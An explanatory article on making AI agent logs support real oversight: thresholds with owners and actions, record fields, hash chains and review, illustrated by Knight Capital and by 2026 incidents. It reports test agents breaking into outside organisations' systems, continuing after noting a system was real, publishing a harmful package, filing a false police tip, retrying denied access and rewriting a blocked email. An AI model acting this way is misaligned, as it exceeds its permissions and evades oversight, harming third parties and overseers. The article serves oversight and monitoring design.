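# Turning AI Agent Logs into Oversight: Recorded Reasons, Scheduled Review and Monitoring with Thresholds, Owners and Required Actions

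## Why storing logs is not the same as overseeing an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. For example, an agent handling a refund looks up the order, checks it against the shop's rules and sends the money, whereas a chatbot answering a question about the refund only produces text. The software around an agent commonly writes a log, which is an automatic, time-ordered record of events. A transcript is the full record of a single run, with its messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. An audit trail is a log complete and protected enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened and under whose authority.

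Storing logs does not change what the agent does. Oversight starts when a particular person is required to review the logs and has the power to act on what they find.

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. The agent can refund up to $200 by itself and must escalate anything larger to a human, who decides the case. Each day it refuses 4% of requests (80), escalates 9% (180) and pays the other 1,740 without anyone checking first. At $200 each, those payments could reach $348,000 a day. If the agent starts accepting a common type of forged receipt, the log will accurately record every bad payment, but the payments will continue until somebody happens to notice.

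### When a number becomes a control

A metric is a number computed from logs, such as the share of requests refused. A control is a measure that changes what happens. A metric becomes a control only when it has a threshold, an owner and a required action. The threshold is a value set in advance, and crossing it obliges the owner to act. The owner is a named role with both the duty and the authority to respond. The required action is also set in advance and has a time limit.

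On the invented retailer's dashboard, one metric might look like this:

> Escalation rate, last full day: 9%

Written as a control, the same metric takes more words:

> If the agent escalates fewer than 6% of a full day's requests, the head of refunds lowers the agent's own limit from $200 to $50 by 10 a.m. the next day. The limit stays at $50 until the head of refunds has read 50 of that day's transcripts and recorded a reason for the fall.

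The 6% is invented, like the other figures. A drop from 180 escalations a day to fewer than 120 could mean that customers sent in fewer large claims, or that the agent has begun to settle cases it should hand over. Someone glancing at the dashboard can pick the more comfortable explanation. The control limits the possible damage before anyone determines the cause.

Each part of that text serves a purpose. Without the 6% threshold, the head of refunds has to decide every morning whether 7% is worrying, and is likely to dismiss it on a busy morning. Without a named role, everyone who sees the figure can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Without a required action, a high figure will probably lead only to a meeting. And if the head of refunds has no permission to change the agent's limit, they cannot carry out the duty the retailer has given them.

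This rule is a definition, and a stricter one than some auditors use. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a 2025 handbook for federal managers from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lists the review of performance indicators among common control activities. Under the handbook, managers are supposed to compare the data and then take appropriate action. The rule above adds only that they decide beforehand what action is appropriate. Not every metric has to meet this rule. Many dashboard figures exist to help people understand a system, and attaching a duty to each would overwhelm the owners, but those figures should not be counted as safeguards.

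Controls also differ in when they act. As GAO defines them, a preventive control avoids an unintended event before it occurs, while a detective control discovers the event afterwards and corrects it in time. Security textbooks often make correction a separate type. O’Reilly's *Understanding the Goals of Controls*, an extract from a certification guide, describes a corrective control as an attempt to reverse an incident's impact. The invented retailer could have all three:

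| Type | At the invented retailer |
|---|---|
| Preventive | The payment system rejects any refund above $200 from the agent |
| Detective | The escalation rule with its 6% threshold |
| Corrective | Staff recover a refund that the agent paid by mistake |

The preventive entry depends on where the limit is set. If the $200 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the payment system will still accept a $2,000 refund, and the retailer is relying on the agent to comply.

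A log is raw material for a detective control. GAO says that how well a detective control works depends on how promptly problems are corrected, so a log that nobody has to read provides evidence but not the rest of the control. GAO also tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. If managers want a preventive control but cannot put one in place, GAO tells them to strengthen their detective controls and make them faster.

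### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital had an unread warning and a limit that was not tied to any action. Its trading software contained no AI model. This is the regulator's account, taken from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

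Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying the flag activated it on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, which left the function with no way to stop.

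From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails naming the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over roughly 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, and its settlement with the SEC added a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

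The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding those emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events. That seems possible but not certain, because a reader would have had to know that Power Peg was supposed to be gone, and then find the missed server in under an hour and a half. The emails had recipients, but nobody was responsible for investigating them.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on an account that collected positions its systems could not match to a customer's order, but according to the SEC, no automated control enforced it. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account at the open. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know the figure already. Knight also had no procedures for handling a serious incident. While the router kept trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers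 where it was working properly, and the old function started running on those as well.

Elsewhere in the firm Knight had done better. A footnote in the SEC's order records that one trading group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies whenever their profit-and-loss limits were exceeded. That is a threshold with a required action, carried out by software. (It still needs an owner, if only to decide when trading may resume.)

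Knight's review of its own controls is a useful example for anyone judging a firm's oversight from its paperwork. The SEC found that the firm's initial assessment largely consisted of listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Knight did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

### What agents add to the problem

Knight's staff could have read 97 emails, but a busy agent's log is too long for one person to read. If the invented refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day and logs eight steps for each, its log grows by 16,000 entries a day. At two minutes per request, reviewing one day's transcripts would take about 67 hours, which is more than eight people could do in an eight-hour day.

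Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, make the same argument about a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, they argue, and the data sits with several companies that do not share it. Automated flagging helps, but a person still has to judge whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as the ability to sort alerts. They point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of the staff in monitoring centres report burnout. They also report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The essay is an opinion piece and doesn't explain how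 the burnout or tool figures were measured. A rise in tools that act directly is plausible, though, and it means that more of the activity nobody reviews has consequences.

Reading entries one at a time would miss some failures anyway. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that the danger often lies in a sequence of permitted steps that together do something nobody authorised. An agent may be allowed to open a confidential file and to send messages outside the company, and could leak the file by doing one after the other. The invented refund agent could similarly pay a $340 claim as two refunds of $170, each under the limit and with a log entry that looks normal.

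They also both end in "success", which may be the hardest part of the problem, because the word means only that the payment system accepted the instruction. Knight's emails at least mentioned an error. When an agent pays the wrong customer, or pays the right customer for a bad reason, the software produces no error because every component carried out its instructions.

A log may not contain enough information to determine whether an action broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results of checking a policy against a log: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the log has too little information to tell. The paper shows that if a policy depends on information that none of the relevant steps recorded, the result is always the third, however many events the log contains. If the invented retailer requires a photograph for any damage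 claim above $100, but its log has no field for photographs, a year of entries will not reveal how often the agent ignored the rule. In an example from the paper, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and that the agent then rewrote the message and got a human to approve it. An auditor cannot tell from this log whether the email was routine or a successful second attempt to get around the policy.

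Nian and colleagues use these cases to distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people tend to confuse. Accountability means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied and who was responsible. Auditability means that the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing is the work of examining that evidence. A system can meet their definition of auditability even if it takes a long time for anyone to discover violations. That is reasonable for a definition of good evidence, but it means that a retailer could buy a fully auditable agent and still have no oversight of it.

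### Whether to block instead

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that money is better spent on stopping bad actions before they happen than on logs, because the refund has already gone out by the time it is logged. Preventive measures include confining the agent to a sealed environment, restricting its tools, or putting software between the agent and its tools to check each call. GAO's preference for preventive controls supports this argument, as does much of what went wrong at Knight.

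Blocking harmful actions before they run also looks practical. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. However, the group built Aegis itself and says that independent replication would strengthen the case, and results from 48 selected attacks are weak evidence of how it would handle others. If the same false alarm rate held for the invented refund agent's 1,740 daily payments, about 21 legitimate refunds a day would be blocked or held. Tallam proposes a more ambitious checker that remembers what the agent did earlier in a session and can pause an action, narrow it, send it to a human or roll it back. It could catch the split refund, but only if someone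 had written a rule about split refunds.

That proviso is the usual reply to the objection. As Srikumar and Nguyen put it, constraints depend on predicting failures, and monitoring is for the failures you can't predict. The Knight case supports them in one respect. The SEC describes a working preventive control on the router that capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price. The cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that kind.

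But that reply is slightly overstated. Knight could have stopped the Power Peg fault without foreseeing it. A firm-wide position limit connected to the router would have cut off trading whatever the cause, and comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it might have done the same. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking both. A limit on harm works against unforeseen causes as long as the harm shows up in the quantity being measured. The invented retailer, for example, could cap total refunds per day to limit the losses from a runaway agent.

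The cap would not stop an agent from paying the usual total to the wrong people. It also would not help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal sends no payment for the software to block. The retailer can find these failures only if someone examines the agent's decisions, which requires a log and a person obliged to use it.

Blocking should come first wherever a firm can name the forbidden action or cap its effect, and reviewed logs have to cover the rest. In practice, blocking and logging overlap. Nian and colleagues point out that the software that blocks a call is also well placed to record it, and that firms still need an explanation for blocked actions and a trace of allowed ones. Tallam, who is mainly interested in stopping actions, wants every decision to leave a record designed for auditors and incident responders, and rejects "logging tagged for compliance" as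 a substitute. Stored records also let a firm search later for kinds of failure it had not thought of when the agent ran, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026.

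## What reviews of old logs found at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and has since been working back through its old records. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own past tests for similar incidents. Records that both companies already held showed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems, or sent them false information, weeks or months earlier.

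The table gives the dates and the detection delay, which is the time from an event until a responsible person knows of it. Where a company gave only the month, the delay is a range that covers every possible day. "Mid-August" counts as 15 August.

| Case | Event | Found | Detection delay | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: earliest of three incidents in cybersecurity tests | April | 24 July | 85–114 days | 27 July (3 days after finding it) |
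| Anthropic: fourth incident in the same kind of test | January | August | 182–242 days | By the September report |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October (9 days) |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal and three other Australian sites | June | Mid-August | About 46–75 days | 10–24 September (about 26–40 days) |
| OpenAI: New South Wales site with bushfire data | June | 29 September | 91–120 days | About 1 October (2 days) |

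All of these agents were in training or in tests, and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards the company puts on its released models, so the cases are a poor guide to how often a shop's refund agent will misbehave. They are better evidence about reviewing, because both companies had the transcripts and the means to search them, and still took between six weeks and eight months to find the misbehavior.

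### Six runs out of 141,006

The first three incidents appear in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each evaluation run, or attempt at a test, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. In six runs, the model got into the real systems of three organisations, and four of those runs affected the same organisation.

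Anthropic started reviewing its old logs on Thursday 23 July, found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 runs. The search took only two days, so the size of the archive doesn't explain why transcripts stored since April had gone unnoticed until July.

In each of the four runs against the same organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning, in plain English, that the system was real, and then carried on. In another run, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 outside systems and stayed up for about an hour before the registry's own security software removed it. Anthropic, which had the full transcript, learned of the package on 24 July.

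Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains why nobody had noticed. The company had built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but that work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, and otherwise generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The post doesn't give the sample size, but a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six at issue.

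In its July account, Anthropic says that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time and checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This is hindsight from the company responsible, but the length of the runs supports the point about real-time monitoring. According to Anthropic's later report, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person alerted early would have had time to step in.

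When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. A firm that relied on complaints instead of reviewing its logs would not have learned from either of them that an agent had gone wrong.

### The batch that the first search missed

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January. The July search had not covered it. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for that search because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent's search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

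The July figure of 141,006 was therefore the number of runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anyone who took it for a complete count would also have dated the earliest incident to April, which was wrong by about three months. The error came from the choice of which runs to review, so reading the chosen transcripts more carefully could not have corrected it.

Anyone judging a review should ask how the reviewers built their list of records and what independent count they checked it against. At 2,000 requests a day, the invented retailer should have 60,000 transcripts for a 30-day month. If the review file holds 57,000, someone has to find the other 3,000 before the retailer reports that it found no problems that month. The count should come from a separate system, such as the one that receives customers' requests. If it came from the agent's own logs, a logging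 fault could remove the same cases from both the count and the review file.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as it had searched in July. These included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as records from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

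The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets the order of events wrong, including in its title. Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it began the larger search. It had found the fourth by scanning a batch that it should have included in July. The order matters to anyone budgeting for a review, because the article implies that only an enormous search could have uncovered the January case.

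The larger search makes a fifth incident of the same kind less likely. It found the four known incidents again, but that is weak evidence that it would find others, since Anthropic knew by then what those four looked like. There is also some reason to doubt an AI reviewer. In the same report, Anthropic describes trying out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has ended. They would have missed the harmful software package, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. The 481-million search caught that incident, so it evidently worked differently, but it could still have missed another incident through a similar mistake.

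### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

"Similar or worse severity" does not rule out smaller incidents, and one came to light on 28 September. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website about unsolved killings. On the night of 18 July, the model filled in the site's tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area.

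Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police department's statement. Anthropic told the department that it discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the automated test responsible and added a further check for future tests. It notified the police on 7 October, nine days after discovering the tip and 81 days after the model sent it. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

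The police also had a record of the tip. After Anthropic's call, they found it among the website's submissions, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* adds that a person normally reviews every tip, so a reviewer might have rejected the false one anyway. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also left the department with no reason to ask who had written the message.

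Checking the transcript against the agent's instructions might not have exposed the problem either. According to Anthropic's 9 October report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but left it free to submit forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but a reviewer working quickly through a list of banned actions could easily have passed it. A reviewer who asked whether the agent had sent anything to an outside party would have found the tip without having to interpret the instructions.

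The September search was also poorly suited to finding this kind of case. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, which are unremarkable in a test on public web pages. A company that wants to find false messages as well as break-ins has to search for both. Anthropic says this incident and the others in its October report had minimal real-world impact, so the report does not contradict the September result. Anderson mentions one of the others, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

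### OpenAI's 50 petabytes

In June, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government bodies' sites "in ways they were not authorised to" while doing research. Zahn quotes the company's posts of 28 and 30 September in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. One site was a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says that the models accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records.

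OpenAI's review found this activity in mid-August, but the company told the agencies between 10 and 24 September, roughly four to six weeks later. It reported the access to the New South Wales site much faster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing a Guardian report, says that OpenAI found the access to non-public bushfire data on 29 September and informed the state after a 48-hour review. The Guardian attributed the later discovery of this case to the volume of data OpenAI has to review.

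The volume of logs cannot explain why weeks passed between finding the Medicare access and reporting it. OpenAI already had the records by then, but had to work out what they meant and whom to tell. The company may have become better at this by late September, or the bushfire case may have been simpler. That case also came after Australia's prime minister had announced the Medicare access, which probably made a slow notification harder to defend. A firm should measure the time to discovery separately from the time between discovery and notification, because faster searching will not shorten the second.

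The law may push companies to report incidents quickly but not to find them quickly. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls, and that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents. It argues that all such duties begin when the company knows about the incident. If that is right, a company that found an incident after eight months and reported it the next day would count as prompt, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. An internal rule can instead count the deadline from the date of the incident.

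OpenAI's search covers about 50 petabytes of records. The company estimates that a person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text. Zahn reports that OpenAI is working backwards month by month on about 7,000 specialised chips, "at a cost of over half a million dollars a day". After a broad search, AI reviewers make three passes, and human investigators examine each case that remains. The Indian Express reports the same daily cost and says OpenAI plans to add more computing power.

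These are OpenAI's own figures. Running 7,000 chips for 24 hours uses 168,000 chip-hours, so $500,000 a day is about $3 per chip-hour. That seems to cover only computing, and the investigators' pay is probably extra. Thirty days at this rate would cost more than $15 million, and Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company has said the review will take months.

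Only part of that expense comes from searching late, since OpenAI would also have paid for computing if it had reviewed the same records as its agents produced them. A late search does add some costs, because staff have to reconstruct old tests and explain to a government why it is hearing in September about something that happened in June. But the daily bill depends mostly on how much OpenAI records and how closely it chooses to review those records. A cheap first filter can greatly reduce that bill. Anthropic's first scan excluded 98% of its transcripts before Claude read any of them, at the risk of missing something important.

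A month into the review, OpenAI had not found another compromise on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, though it expected to find more cases. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and it prefers to notify when in doubt. It says that a notice does not mean that a model accessed private information or compromised a system. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many runs OpenAI had searched.

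### Whether an earlier review would have prevented the harm

Suppose the invented retailer's agent starts paying five forged claims a day, at $150 each. If the retailer finds out after 72 days, as Anthropic did with the false tip, it has made 360 bad payments and lost $54,000. Finding out after one day would limit the loss to $750, and each day taken off the delay saves that same amount.

The 2026 cases were different because most of the harm in each came from a single run or a handful of runs. Someone reading the Philadelphia transcript the next morning could have told the police in July and stopped the test ten weeks sooner, but only a check during the run could have kept the false tip from being sent.

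The better argument for early review is that it might prevent repeat incidents. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in tests from the same partner, and each time a misconfiguration had left internet access open. If someone had read the January transcript in January, Anthropic would have had about two months or more to check that partner's other tests before the April incident. It is reasonable to think such a check would have prevented at least one of the three later incidents, though the published accounts do not establish that the faults were identical.

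It also assumes that the reader would have recognised the problem and somebody would have fixed it. Anthropic's August post shows that reviewers don't always recognise a problem, even when it has been flagged. In a separate programme, the company's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

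Tests run after the fact have a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. It built those monitors after studying the incidents, so the result is encouraging but is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar failure than a repeat. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the Medicare agent's behaviour should have raised a red flag, because it was denied access by one route and then tried another. Watching for this is sensible, but research agents routinely run into broken links and closed pages, so a rule that flagged every second attempt would probably produce more alerts than its owner could review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's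 admission that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### How many incidents remain unfound

The table covers only incidents that somebody found. An incident from January that nobody has found yet already has a longer delay than any listed there, but it isn't included in any average. Anthropic's fourth incident was in that position until August. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than these cases suggest, but they don't show by how much.

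Dividing seven bad runs by the number of transcripts searched does not give a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many bad runs the searches missed and because the 481 million transcripts include much material in which a break-in was never likely. A second team could improve the estimate by searching the same records independently. If it found nearly everything the first team had found and nothing new, that would be some evidence that few incidents remained undiscovered, provided the two teams did not tend to miss the same kinds of incident. Planting known test cases among the transcripts would give another estimate of how many incidents a search misses.

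METR may be able to do some of this at Anthropic. It has access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and that both sides can extend.

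## Deciding what to record about each action

Anthropic and OpenAI could investigate runs from months earlier because they had kept the transcripts. A firm setting up an agent has to choose what to record before the agent starts work, because it can't add missing fields to old logs. A good way to choose is to list the questions a reviewer will ask, then check that the log will contain enough information to answer each one.

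### One refund, field by field

At the invented retailer, a customer reports that a $140 lamp arrived broken and attaches a photograph, which the retailer requires for any damage claim above $100. The agent takes eight steps. It opens the request, looks up the order, checks the customer's earlier claims, opens the photograph, reads the refund rules, decides to pay, instructs the payment system and emails the customer. Each step gets its own record. This is the record for the payment, with invented values:

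| Field | Value | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 48213 | Which other steps belonged to this refund? |
| Step identifier | Step 7 | Is a step missing or out of order? |
| Time | 12 May, sent 14:03:07, answered 14:03:08 | Which limits applied at that moment? |
| Agent version | Refund agent 3.2 | Did the mistakes begin with a software update? |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version name | Did the mistakes begin when the supplier changed the model? |
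| Instructions in force | Prompt 41, refund rules 12 | Did the agent break the rules or follow bad ones? |
| Authority | Customer 7719 asked; rule 4 lets the agent pay up to $200 | Who or what allowed this payment? |
| Tool call and parameters | Pay $140 to the original card for order 90155, photograph 3 attached | Did the right amount go to the right person, with the evidence the rules require? |
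| Result | Accepted, payment reference P-5520 | Did the money leave? |
| Approval | None; rule 4 requires none | Did a human check this, and should one have? |

The record also needs the agent's stated reason, which takes separate work to collect and test.

The approval field should never be blank. A blank could mean that nobody approved the payment or that the logging software failed to record the approval, and a reviewer can't tell which. Nian and colleagues describe the same difficulty with whole phases of a run and suggest writing a marker when each phase begins and ends, though they treat the measurement problem as unsolved.

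When a human approves an action, the record should include the information they had available. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, "approved by a supervisor after nine seconds, photograph not opened" is a much more useful entry than "approved".

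The authority field is easy to confuse with the agent's login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reviewer needs to know which credential an agent used and also whose authority it was exercising, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. The refund agent uses the same payment credential 1,740 times a day, so a reviewer can't tell from the credential whether a payment was made under rule 4 or ordered by a supervisor. The chain gets longer if one agent hands work to another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the log names the agent that called an outside service but omits the agent that started the task.

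A payment reference is more useful in the result field than the word "accepted", because staff can use the reference to find the payment on the bank's statement, which the agent did not write.

### Runs in which nothing happened

A retailer that wants a smaller log might keep only the refusals and escalations, which make up 260 of the invented retailer's 2,000 daily requests. It could then no longer calculate rates, because the log would not show the total number of requests, and 180 escalations is 9% of 2,000 requests but 15% of 1,200. It would also have no baseline, meaning a period of ordinary behaviour to compare later behaviour with.

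The reduced log would also omit the cases most likely to hide a problem. If an agent accepts a forged receipt, it pays the claim and closes the run normally, so the bad payment is among the 1,740 that the retailer decided not to record.

The failure rate should also include runs that crash. If the software writes a record only when a run finishes, crashed runs are missing from the log and the measured failure rate is too low. Writing a record at the start of every run avoids this.

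### The five properties in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues set out five properties that a system needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an action. Each one answers a different question:

- Action recoverability: what happened? A log that notes a payment but omits the amount fails here.
- Lifecycle coverage: in what context? The log has to show retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers as well as the final action.
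- Policy checkability: can the auditor decide from the record whether the action complied?
- Responsibility attribution: who was responsible, back through any chain of people, agents and tools?
- Evidence integrity: can the auditor trust that nobody has altered the record?

The paper proposes measurements for each property, two of which show how a log can look complete without being useful. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that the log keeps for each recorded action. If the invented retailer logs all 1,740 payments but keeps only six of the ten fields in the table, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 60%. The paper doesn't say what score is good enough, because that depends on the risks and rules of each deployment.

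Nian and colleagues compared 11 published tools, frameworks and proposals against the five properties and found that none covered all five. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected, and only two of the 11 offered any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection for their records. The comparison reflects what researchers specified in papers, some of which were not meant to support an audit.

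Nian and colleagues also scanned the code of six open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, and about 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These findings are limited evidence about logging, because a project could have many such security flaws and still keep a good log. The group acknowledges that it used security as a stand-in for auditability, built the scanner itself, and examined no commercial systems. It also hasn't yet taken a deployed system through a full audit. The five properties are still a sensible checklist, but the study didn't measure how often company logs fail it.

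### A proposed format for the record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This is an individual draft, which can be submitted without any IETF endorsement. It is not a standard, and a vendor that cites it to advertise "IETF-standard logging" is overstating its status. The draft expires on 19 February 2027 and, according to its own notice, should be cited only as "work in progress".

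The format has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's version, the type of action, its outcome, and identifiers for the run and the record. The most useful field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A denial or an escalation must have a record from before the action, because one written afterwards can't prove that anything was held back. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif asks for two linked records whenever an agent moves money or changes something outside itself, the first for the decision to allow the action and the second for the result. If the refund agent's software crashed halfway through a payment, staff would see that the second record was missing and know to check whether the money had gone.

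The draft has some gaps compared with the table above. The model's version is optional, although a supplier can change the model while the retailer's own software stays the same. Sharif recommends a code for the agent's configuration at the start of each run, but doesn't require it. The draft has a field for a human who intervenes, but no separate one for a human who only approves. The outcome field could also mislead someone counting refusals. "Denied" means that a policy or permission check blocked the action, so a refund agent that turns down a claim would probably log the outcome as "success" because it completed the decision.

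A bigger difference is that the draft keeps the content of actions out of the log. It stores only hashes of a tool's parameters and the agent's reasoning. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one, so someone with a copy of the data can check it against the hash. Nobody can read the data from the hash alone. In Sharif's example of a £500 transfer, the log gives the amount only as a cost estimate and describes the result as "success". The recipient appears only in hashed data, so a reviewer could not tell from the log who received the money.

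Sharif proposes keeping the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls and linking it to the log by record number. This design is reasonable if the raw data is kept for at least as long as the log. If the raw data expires first, the reviewer can't check the logged code against it.

### What a hash chain proves

Sharif also uses hashes to reveal changes to the log. Each record contains the hash of the record before it:

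> prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS arranges the previous record's fields in a fixed layout, so that the same record always produces the same text. SHA-256 computes the hash, and "hex" writes it out as 64 characters. Here is an invented chain of three records, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 4 allows a refund of $140 | None |
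| 2 | Agent instructs the payment system to pay $140 | 3f9a |
| 3 | Payment system accepts | b71c |

If someone later changes $140 to $40 in record 1, that record's hash becomes 88d2. Record 2 still holds the old hash, 3f9a, so a check of the chain fails there. The person could write 88d2 into record 2, but that would change record 2's hash, which would no longer match the b71c in record 3. They would then have to correct record 3 as well.

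A person who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, which is little work with only three records, and leave a chain that passes every check. The last record can also be altered undetected, because no later record holds its hash. The chain is only good evidence if the latest hash is also stored somewhere that person can't reach. Sharif recommends a separate store that accepts additions but no changes, and suggests digital signatures as further protection. Nian and colleagues rank records in four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains, and signed records, which an outsider can verify without relying on the original system.

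Even a well-protected hash chain proves only that nobody has altered the records since the software wrote them. The chain preserves any errors in the original records, and an unrecorded event leaves no gap in the hashes.

Whole runs can also disappear. Each run in Sharif's format starts a new chain, so deleting every record of one refund leaves the chains for the other 1,999 intact. The retailer would notice the deletion only by comparing the number of runs with a count from another system, which it should do before any review.

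Deleting records for privacy reasons creates another weakness. Under EU data protection law, people can ask a firm to erase their data, and Sharif lets the firm replace a record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash. A checking program then accepts the break in the chain. But anyone who can edit the log could use the same method to hide an embarrassing payment, claiming it was an erasure request. Someone other than the log's administrator should therefore approve and list each deletion.

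### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that can write to its log can leave things out or get them wrong, and one that can switch the log off can act with no record. This can happen even if the agent isn't deceptive. For example, an agent with access to a server's files might delete the log folder while clearing disk space, or it might follow instructions hidden in a customer's message.

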